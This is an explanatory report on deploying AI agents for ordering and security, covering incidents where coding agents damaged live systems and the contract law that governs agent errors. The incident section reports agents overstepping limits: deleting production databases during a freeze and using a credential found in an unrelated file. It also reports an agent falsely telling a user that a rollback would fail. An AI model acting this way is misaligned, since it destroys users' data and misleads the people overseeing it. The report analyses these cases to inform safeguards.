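The cap works by stopping panic buying. An agent that runs out of stock can't afford to place a huge order, so the firms above it in the chain don't receive a false signal of high demand. Demand data barely helped GPT-5 mini once it had a cap. Qwen-3 4B, which already ordered well, saved only 3% with the cap and 7% with the data.

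The 33% and 77% savings over student teams, mentioned earlier, also come from this shorter game. A few disastrous games raised the students' average cost to 3,207, while the median team spent only 1,735. Without the cap, GPT-5 mini therefore did worse than the median team, and with the cap it did slightly better.

More information didn't always help. When the agents also received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than when they saw only the current week's demand.

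Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games with random demand, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make the cheaper decisions more likely. They then ran the standard 25-week game 30 times.

| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Budget cap | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
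| Training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Training reduced the average cost by 40% and the cost of the worst run by 52%. The cap reduced the average by 22% and the worst run's cost by 45%, so it gave most of the protection against bad runs without any training. Both methods also reduced the agent bullwhip seen in the earlier tests.

The cap had an unrealistic advantage, however, because the researchers set it at twice the total customer demand in the game, which a real firm wouldn't know in advance.

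The successful training also pooled the experience of all four firms in one shared model. When each firm trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent companies may be unwilling to share the data that pooled training needs.

Long and colleagues conclude that firms don't need both training and a cap, since adding a cap to the trained model brought only small gains. But average demand in the training games was 5–20 units a week, and the model might behave differently if demand rose to 200. A cap has little downside and would still apply at that level.

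### The price of limits

A cap that suits normal weeks can block the right order when demand jumps. In the earlier example, if demand doubled to 200 units a week, the correct order would be about 484 units, while the forgetful agent's mistaken order in a normal week was 284. Any fixed cap high enough to allow the first order would also allow the second, so the purchasing system would need to adjust the cap or prompt someone to explain what has changed.

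Supplier lists have the same drawback. If an approved supplier goes bankrupt, the agent may find another that can deliver in three days but be unable to buy from it.

Holding these orders for approval is usually better than rejecting them, because the buyer may know about the sudden demand or the bankruptcy. During an attack, however, holding an action for approval could be as bad as rejecting it.

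Narrow access rights can leave a security agent unable to stop an attack it has correctly identified. For example, an agent that can disable only employees' accounts cannot block an attacker who is using the credentials of the company's backup program. It can only raise an alarm while the attacker copies files. If the agent could disable any credentials, it could stop this attack, but at another time it might stop the backups or the payment system by mistake.

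Cai and colleagues' experiment gives a rough measure of this trade-off. When they raised the confidence that GuardedAct needed to act alone from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to under 2%, but the recovery rate fell from 94% to 65%. The share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%.

These figures conflict with another result in the paper, in which removing the confidence check reduced recovery by 14–20 percentage points. At the 0.3 setting, the check held back only 5% of actions, so removing it should have made little difference. The increase in work for staff is easier to trust, because a stricter threshold always sends staff more actions.

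A company can prepare for unusual attacks by creating an emergency role with broader permissions that expires after an hour. The agent would request the role, and an on-call analyst could grant it with one tap. The analyst would only have to decide whether the emergency was real, which is faster than approving each action. But the agent could do much more damage during that hour if it were wrong, so the role should still not allow it to delete backups.

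## What happened when agents damaged live systems

The best-documented cases of AI agents damaging live cloud systems involve coding and operations agents, which write software and manage the machines it runs on. None of the agents below was a security or ordering agent, but the cases are relevant because the agents had the same kind of cloud access that a remediation agent needs, often without the hard limits that could have stopped them.

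### The Replit database, July 2025

Replit sells a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it to build a web app. The app and its database of executive contacts ran on Replit, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

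Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had been working in development, the area for unfinished software, and had deleted data from production, the live system. The agent evidently had access to both, and nothing outside the model enforced the freeze.

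When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its database queries returned nothing. The language model generated that explanation afterward, so it isn't a record of what led to the command. But if the agent was right about the empty queries, its error was similar to that of the triage agents that dismissed attacks when their searches found nothing.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Vanlightly notes that Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already described rollbacks as covering database changes. The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have abandoned recoverable data. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent rated the incident 95 out of 100 on a scale of data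 catastrophes, although the damage was reversible.

Replit and Lemkin largely agreed about the cause. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI wouldn't have prevented the deletion, although he would have challenged what the agent told him afterwards. Separate databases could have prevented the deletion regardless of how much the user knew about AI.

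### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon also sells to customers, change the system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report and Amazon's replies.

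According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve the change, but the engineers didn't need that approval here. By default, Kiro also asks for authorisation before each action. The published accounts don't make clear whether someone had switched this off, which would be a problem of too much autonomy, or had approved the deletion without realising what it would do, which would be a failure of human review.

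The damage was small by AWS standards. Amazon says the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, left computing, storage and databases untouched, and led to no customer inquiries. In its statement, the company calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't say how long it lasted or how engineers restored the service.

Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. In its published statement, however, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Much of both accounts could be true, since the newspaper's is mostly about what Kiro did and Amazon's is about why Kiro was able to do it.

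The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second event. Amazon employees told the newspaper about another incident, involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer, and one senior AWS employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon told the newspaper that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. It went further in its published statement, calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if something broke inside the company without affecting AWS. Outsiders can't check, because Amazon's written analysis of the December interruption is internal.

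Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder argues that adding safeguards only after the event is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. The new rule fits either explanation, since a second engineer can catch a bad change whether a person or an agent proposed it, but it does suggest that the weakness went beyond one engineer's mistake. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders were also pressing staff to use the tool, setting a goal of 80% weekly use and tracking adoption closely.

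### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One of them stopped shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours.

Amazon links one of the recent incidents to an AI tool that drew a wrong conclusion from an outdated internal wiki. The tool only gave advice, and an engineer who had the necessary access decided to follow it. Amazon says its systems should have limited the effect of the mistake more than they did. The company says it has fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance, but it doesn't identify the outage or say how much damage it caused.

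The dispute began with a briefing note for an internal meeting. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note described a "trend of incidents" with a high blast radius and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, adds that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

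Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. The two accounts may cover different periods. The note described a pattern going back to the third quarter, whereas Amazon's reply concerns outages over roughly a week, so the reply could be accurate without settling what happened in the preceding months.

Amazon also says the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI". This is hard to reconcile with its own account that the engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice, unless "cause" refers only to the missing limit on the damage.

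Amazon's response is similarly unclear. The company denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. But CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, who oversees the retail site's infrastructure, wrote to staff about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. That could mean additional checks on every such change, whether or not anyone used AI to make it.

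The incident also shows that human approval can fail when the person relies on the same faulty information as the tool.

### The PocketOS database, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment for software that isn't yet live. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

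In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the agent tried to fix a mismatch in login credentials by deleting a volume, or storage area, in the company's account with Railway, a cloud provider. The agent looked for a token, which works as a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. With a single request, the agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored in the same volume.

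PocketOS had written rules for the agent, and Cursor's own instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Neither stopped the agent from requesting the deletion, and Railway's programming interface carried it out without requiring confirmation. Giving Railway's side, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface, which scripts and agents call directly, took effect immediately.

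The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct later reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. He doesn't specify what it used in this case. The deletion still caused a weekend of emergency work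 and disruption at the rental counters.

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they lay in the design of its service. He writes that customers couldn't restrict what a Railway token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or one environment within it. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. But as he describes them, the narrower tokens limit only where software can act, so a project token might still have been able to delete that project's volumes.

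Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and now delays backup deletions too. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that Crane also faced criticism on social media.

Crane emphasizes what he calls the agent's written confession, a list of the rules it had broken. Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which may be wrong. Railway's confirmation of the deletion request is better evidence of what happened, but it doesn't show why the agent made the request. TechRadar recommends recording every command with the time and the system's state before and after, so investigators don't have to ask the agent to reconstruct events from memory.

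### Bad decisions and bad access

In most of the incidents above, an agent attempted something harmful because it erred, and the attempt succeeded because access was misconfigured. The PocketOS agent would not have deleted a volume if it had never tried to, or if its token had worked only for domains.

A simple formula shows how the two combine:

expected incidents per year = *n* × *q* × *a*

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *q* is the probability that the agent attempts something harmful during a task, and *a* is the share of harmful attempts that the access controls let through. If a firm gives its agents 20,000 tasks a year and they attempt something harmful in one task out of 2,000, they make 10 harmful attempts. If the access controls stop half of those attempts, the firm can expect five incidents a year.

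A model that made half as many errors would reduce the five incidents to 2.5. Tighter access controls that let through only 5% of harmful attempts would reduce the five to 0.5. But if the firm tripled the number of tasks and changed nothing else, it could expect 15 incidents.

Amazon has said it hasn't seen evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if that is right, an agent that works faster than an engineer can cause more incidents in a year by doing more work. An engineer might also have overly broad access for years without using most of it, whereas the PocketOS agent searched for a credential that would let it finish its task.

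Firms can control an agent's access more reliably than they can control the model's judgment. The table compares how three measures might have affected the incidents in which an agent deleted something.

| Incident | Credentials that can't delete production | Second person must approve each deletion | Deletion takes effect after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented it | Would probably have prevented it | Would have left time to cancel |
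| Cost Explorer | Would have prevented it, but might have blocked legitimate changes | Would probably have prevented it | Might have prevented the outage |
| PocketOS | Would have prevented it | Would probably have prevented it, if Railway enforced the rule | Would have made the data easy to restore |

A delay helps only if the service keeps running in the meantime or somebody notices that it has stopped. It must also cover every way to perform the action, as the difference between Railway's website and its API shows.

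A fourth case shows why removing the right to delete isn't always practical. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. A small setup mistake on his new laptop left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent erased the live network, its services and a database holding years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support.

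Cleaning up duplicates requires permission to delete something, so a ban on all deletions would also have stopped the legitimate work. The firm or engineer needs to keep duplicates and live systems in separate accounts, or protect the live database individually. Grigorev mostly blamed himself. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting it handle the changes from start to finish had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. If he had reviewed the plan himself, he might have noticed the live database in the list, unless he had misunderstood the system in the same way the agent did.

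This problem is worse for security and ordering agents, because they can do serious damage with the access they are supposed to have, such as the right to disable accounts or to buy from approved suppliers. Tighter access can limit the damage from such errors, but a firm has to test the agent's decisions to make errors less frequent.

The explanation also affects who looks responsible. "User error" suits a company that sells the agent, because customers usually choose what access to give it. "The AI went rogue" can suit a customer who stored a powerful token in an ordinary file, or a cloud provider whose interface allowed irreversible deletions without confirmation. In its post, Railway describes the agent's behaviour at length, but it also admits faults in its own product and lists the changes it made, which makes the post more useful than most company statements about such events.

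### The missing cases

Detailed public accounts of security agents doing comparable damage to a company's services are hard to find, although Enriquez's warning about false attack signals and Microsoft's 99% precision figure both suggest that wrong containments occur. The spring 2025 incident in which analysts mistook Defender's response for a spreading attack doesn't qualify, because the software had contained a real threat.

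There is even less public evidence about ordering agents. The office shop that sold tungsten cubes at a loss dealt in small sums, and most of the larger failures happened in simulations. This doesn't show that such agents rarely buy far too much or too little. Perhaps few firms let language models set large orders yet, or firms have kept their losses private.

Companies often have no obligation to publish an operational mistake. If a containment agent locks 300 employees out for a morning, the company loses working time, but data breach notification laws may not apply because no outsider has stolen any data. A retailer that overbuys can sell the goods at a discount and include the loss in its ordinary write-offs. An unnecessary purchase of $2 million would hardly show in the accounts of a chain that holds $5 billion of stock.

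Firms also have reasons not to disclose these incidents. A customer may have agreed to keep its dealings with a software vendor confidential, and a vendor won't want competitors to use its agent's mistakes to win sales. A security team may worry that a detailed account would teach attackers how to trigger the same shutdown. In purchasing, the firm may not know whether the agent made a mistake or the result was bad luck.

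Among the cases that did become public, Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs, Grigorev wrote about his own mistake, and employees or internal documents revealed the Amazon incidents. The company that supplied the agent was not the first to disclose the damage in any of them. Failures are more likely to become public this way if they are sudden and dramatic, such as a deleted database, and affect people with an audience. A planner who finds eight months of slightly excessive orders is less likely to write a popular post about it.

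Two of the largest recent failures came from ordinary automation. In one, on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its protection software. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking program let the file through, and customers' machines installed it automatically, without giving administrators a chance to review it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand. The company later began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

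Amazon likewise blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo, Engadget reports. Both events show that automatic changes can cause far more damage than the Cost Explorer or PocketOS incidents did, even when no AI agent chooses the changes. Neither event is evidence of how well AI agents make decisions.

Public incident databases only partly fill the gap. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that reports "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's material on Cost Explorer includes a blog post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026). The post presents the disputed version as settled fact and calls Kiro an internal tool, even though Amazon sells it. These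 entries can help researchers find a case, but a firm that wants to learn from one should read the statements of the people involved.

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give an error rate, because nobody publishes how many tasks similar agents finished without harm. One deleted database in 1,000 tasks would be a reason to stop using an agent, while one in 100 million might compare well with human engineers. A firm can calculate an error rate for its own agents by counting every action they attempt, including those its access controls refuse, which reveal bad decisions that did no damage.

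## Who is bound by an agent's orders and who pays for its errors

Suppose a retailer wants 28,400 units of a product on hand or on the way, and 20,000 are already in transit. Its ordering agent should buy 8,400, but it leaves out the in-transit stock and orders 28,400 at $10 each. Nobody reviews the order, the supplier's software accepts it, and the warehouse ships the goods. The retailer now has 20,000 units it doesn't need and an invoice for $284,000. It can refuse to pay only if there is no contract, or if the law releases it from the contract because of the mistake.

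### An order that nobody read

The retailer is normally bound by a contract even if no human decided to make it. Section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for American states, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's enactment of the rule.

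The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. According to the official comments, the agent is a tool of the person who uses it, and the intention a contract requires comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. In one example from the comments, a computer issues a purchase order when it receives certain inventory information. The order belongs to the firm, just as if an employee had typed it.

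The Act applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. It leaves ordinary contract law in place. Its drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw software that learns from experience and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A language-model agent that sends orders without review already fits the definition's wording.

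The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes the same approach and explicitly includes systems whose output nobody can fully predict. UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for lawmakers. It has legal force only in countries that enact it, but it shows how countries may update their rules.

Under the model law, a court can't reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it. The law attributes the system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone doesn't change this. The guide lists factors that help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the retailer rents its agent from a software company, these factors still point to the retailer, because it set the agent's limits and wanted the goods.

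An internal limit may not help either. If the retailer tells its agent never to order more than 10,000 units, a supplier who does not know this has no reason to doubt a larger order. The retailer could instead agree with the supplier in advance that any order above 10,000 counts only after a named buyer confirms it. The model law gives priority to such agreed procedures when a court decides whose action an order was. The agreement would serve the same purpose as a hard limit in the purchasing system, and would still apply if that limit failed.

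Businesses may soon have standard contract terms for who is bound by an agent's orders and who pays for its errors. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of such terms for the European Law Institute, which had not yet approved them when the draft appeared in May 2026.

### When a mistake undoes the contract

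The retailer's remaining argument is that it made a mistake. The strength of that argument depends on the kind of mistake and what the supplier knew.

An agent could wrongly order 28,400 in two ways. It might calculate the right quantity, 8,400, but write 28,400 in the order, which is a mistake about a term of the contract. Or it might leave the in-transit stock out of its calculation and order the quantity it decided on, which is a mistake about the circumstances, in this case the retailer's own stock.

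The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) relied on this distinction in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute about automated trading, and drew on two English cases. In the first, from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. A seller who merely knows that the buyer has misled himself about the oats' age can still enforce the sale, unless their age was part of the bargain. In the second, from 2008, a company settled a claim for shipping delays after its employee used the wrong date for the end of unloading, 13 October instead of 24 October. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement still stood.

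A court that applied this reasoning would probably hold the retailer to the contract despite the forgotten in-transit stock, even if the supplier had guessed what had happened. It would release the retailer because of the writing error only if the supplier knew of that error. The contract would then be void, so the retailer would also have no right to the 8,400 units it needed.

Singapore's courts also have a more flexible power to set aside a contract when the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably, for example by exploiting it. The court left open whether this power extends to mistakes about circumstances.

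American law is somewhat more generous to the mistaken party. Under the *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of the case law, a party that was mistaken about a basic assumption can cancel the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. But this doesn't apply if the mistaken party bears the risk of the mistake, and a court could easily decide that a buyer bears the risk of miscounting its own stock.

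Suppliers will often have an innocent explanation for a strange quantity. A retailer that normally buys 8,000 units may buy 28,400 for a promotion, but hardly anyone sells a $10 product for 10 cents on purpose. The retailer's case would be even weaker if the supplier's sales manager asked whether 28,400 was correct and the agent said yes.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* has a separate rule for changes and errors in messages. If the parties have agreed on a check that would detect an error, and only one of them carries it out, that party can cancel the effect of the faulty message. Suppose both companies agree to exchange a confirmation that repeats the quantity. The retailer's system sends its confirmation for 8,400 units, but the supplier ignores it and ships 28,400. The retailer can cancel the order. If the retailer had skipped the check, it could not use this rule.

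The official comments call a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error". If no check agreed by the parties applies, the general law of mistake governs. The special rule may not cover the error about the forgotten stock, because the agent made it before sending anything.

| What went wrong | What the supplier knew or did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent forgot in-transit stock | Had no reason to suspect a mistake | Retailer must pay |
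| Agent forgot in-transit stock | Knew about the mistake | Retailer must probably pay in Singapore, but may have a defence in the US |
| Agent chose 8,400 but wrote 28,400 | Had no reason to suspect a mistake | Retailer must pay |
| Agent chose 8,400 but wrote 28,400 | Knew about the mistake | Retailer can probably escape the contract |
| Agent chose 8,400 but wrote 28,400 | Skipped an agreed check that the retailer carried out | Retailer can cancel the order under the US Act |

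The Act gives more protection to people who make mistakes when dealing with a machine. If a supplier's salesperson types a price of $1 instead of $10 into a form run by the retailer's agent, and the agent offers no chance to correct it, the salesperson may be able to undo the sale. To do so, the salesperson must report the mistake promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. The parties can't remove this right by contract. A firm whose agent negotiates with suppliers therefore has a reason to have the agent show suppliers their offers again before accepting them.

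Even a retailer with no legal defence may not lose the full $200,000 that the surplus cost. If it sells the 20,000 extra units for $6 each, it loses $80,000, plus storage. If the supplier takes them back for a 15% fee and the return freight costs $10,000, it loses $40,000. Returning the units is also faster than a lawsuit, and a supplier that hopes to sell to the retailer again may agree to it.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

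If both sides use software, it isn't obvious how either could know about the other's mistake at the time of the sale. *Quoine v B2C2* is the leading attempt to answer this.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. When the exchange had too few orders to show a normal price, B2C2's program offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether at about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price. In April 2017, a fault that Quoine caused left the exchange short of orders. Quoine's system then automatically closed other customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

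B2C2 won when a majority of four judges upheld the decision that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. The judges refused to consider what the traders would have said if they had met face to face, because the traders had chosen to let programs trade without a final check of the terms.

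The court asked whether the person who programmed B2C2's software knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. What he learned between writing the program and the trade also counted. Otherwise, a trader could discover a fault in someone else's system, leave the program running and claim not to have known about the fault when the program was written.

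The programmer had set the high price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he hadn't foreseen the chain of failures that led to the trades. The next morning he wrote to Quoine about a "major" database breakdown, which the court saw as the reaction of someone who hadn't planned to exploit it. In any case, the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

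The same test would probably leave the retailer bound. Whoever programmed the supplier's software to accept any order it could fill surely knew that some orders would be mistakes, but most would be genuine. The result might differ if the programmer had designed the software to detect agents that fail to count in-transit stock and to ship their orders before anyone could cancel.

The judges were discussing deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. They could trace B2C2's offer to the person who had programmed it. This is much harder with a language-model agent. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the supplier's business, and the manager who wrote the agent's instructions may never have thought about mistaken orders. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses how Singapore's rules on mistake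 should apply to such systems.

Suppose the supplier also uses a language-model agent, which logs "three times the usual order, probably an error, accept", and no employee reads the entry before the goods ship. A court could treat the log as the supplier's knowledge, since the supplier chose to let the agent decide. It could instead hold that only people can know things, which would let a firm avoid being held to know about errors by removing its staff from the process. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind in such cases but left the question to judges.

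The model law offers countries an optional rule on unexpected actions. Under this rule, the supplier couldn't rely on the order if the retailer couldn't reasonably have expected its agent to place it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer didn't expect it. A retailer whose agent had already forgotten in-transit stock twice that year would struggle to show that it couldn't have expected the order. Keeping records of an agent's errors helps a firm correct them, but those records may also be used to prove that the firm should have expected further errors.

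### What an agent tells other people

An agent can also cost its firm money by giving wrong information. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, concerned a passenger, Jake Moffatt, who asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on his ticket, but it linked to a page with the correct rule, that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Air Canada refused to give him a refund.

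Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

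The Air Canada decision is easy to overrate. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and judges elsewhere can ignore it. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't supply a copy, so the tribunal never decided whether well-written terms would have protected the airline.

The reasoning is still persuasive, because the claim didn't depend on how the chatbot worked. A supplier might make a similar claim if a retailer's purchasing agent wrote that the retailer would need 50,000 more units in the spring and the supplier hired staff to make them. But the supplier would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the message, which is harder for a company with lawyers and a written supply contract than for a grieving passenger, especially if the contract makes forecasts non-binding.

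### When a security agent shuts down a service

Wrong containments raise different questions, because the firm is usually trying to make somebody else pay for its loss rather than to escape a contract.

Suppose a company sells concert tickets online. When a popular tour goes on sale, the company's security agent mistakes the rush of buyers for an attack and disables the account that connects the website to the payment system. Sales stop for four hours. The company loses $600,000 in profit, pays $50,000 for emergency work and gives customers $150,000 in refunds and credits. It pays the agent's vendor $120,000 a year.

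To recover anything from the vendor, the company must first show that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty. This may be difficult if the product worked as described. A vendor that advertises 99% precision has already warned customers that some containments will be wrong. The vendor may also argue that the customer chose to let the agent disable accounts without approval, or failed to exclude the payment account. Amazon made a similar argument when it blamed the Cost Explorer interruption on a misconfigured role.

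Contract terms then reduce the amount. In Security Management, Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the head of a security company, observed that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind. An exclusion removes a type of loss, such as lost profit, while a cap limits the total. Suppose the ticket company's contract excludes lost profit and caps everything else at one year's fees.

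| Stage of the claim | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Total loss | $800,000 |
| After the exclusion of lost profit | $200,000 |
| After the cap of one year's fees | $120,000 |

Even if it wins, the company recovers only 15% of its loss. If the contract also excludes indirect losses and a court counts the refunds and credits as indirect, it recovers only the $50,000 for emergency work. A customer that negotiates should therefore consider both the cap and the exclusion. Tripling the cap to $360,000 would raise the recovery only to $200,000, because the exclusion would still bar recovery of the lost profit.

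Terms can also bind the company that wrote them. Under Quoine's contract, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that this restricted only its customers, but the court disagreed because the clause made no such distinction. Quoine had therefore broken its own terms by reversing the trades. A security vendor that promises in its contract never to touch accounts on an exclusion list would face a similar problem if its agent disabled one.

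The retailer with too much stock could try the same kind of claim against the vendor of its ordering agent. UNCITRAL's guide states that treating the order as the retailer's own action doesn't affect such a claim. But the vendor's exclusions and cap would still apply, and the vendor could ask why the retailer's purchasing system had no limit on orders.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The most important test of these terms in security software is the dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike, which doesn't involve an AI agent. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024. It sued in a Georgia state court that October, and CrowdStrike sued Delta in return.

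In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss Delta's case. Press reports of the ruling are hard to reconcile. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue "much of" its lawsuit, including an attempt to prove gross negligence, a far more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised the parts of the case Delta had lost.

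Much of the difference concerns the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from suing for negligence to recover money it lost because a contract went wrong. Delta had a reason to try a negligence claim, because its 2022 contract with CrowdStrike caps liability and excludes indirect losses. The judge rejected Delta's general arguments against the rule, noting that both companies were sophisticated and could have agreed to avoid it.

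The judge let the gross negligence claim proceed. According to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*, she cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer, as well as the CrowdStrike president's public admission that the company did something "horribly wrong". Courts in many places won't let a contract limit liability for gross negligence, so the cap may not protect CrowdStrike if Delta proves its claim.

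At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was negligent. It allowed the case to proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, an investor disclosure covering events up to at least August 2025, still lists Delta's complaint among the company's legal proceedings. In 2024, Kolochenko had called the negligence claim unlikely to succeed. The claim has lasted longer than his assessment suggested, but his warning about caps may still prove right.

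Delta's allegation is more threatening to vendors of security agents than an ordinary mistaken containment. A vendor can argue that occasional errors are unavoidable if it tested its detector carefully and released it in stages, but its defence would be much weaker if it had sent an untested model to every customer on the same morning.

### What customers can claim

The ticket company's customers have a contract with it, not with its security vendor. If the ticket company owes them refunds, it can't avoid paying by blaming its agent. Under UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system doesn't excuse a party for breaking a rule of law, and the law's guide extends this to breaking a contract. But the company's terms may limit what it owes, for instance by promising refunds but not compensation for a missed concert.

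Delta is in the same position. ITPro reports that passengers have brought a class action claiming the airline refused refunds after the outage. Their claim concerns what Delta owed them, regardless of why the computers failed.

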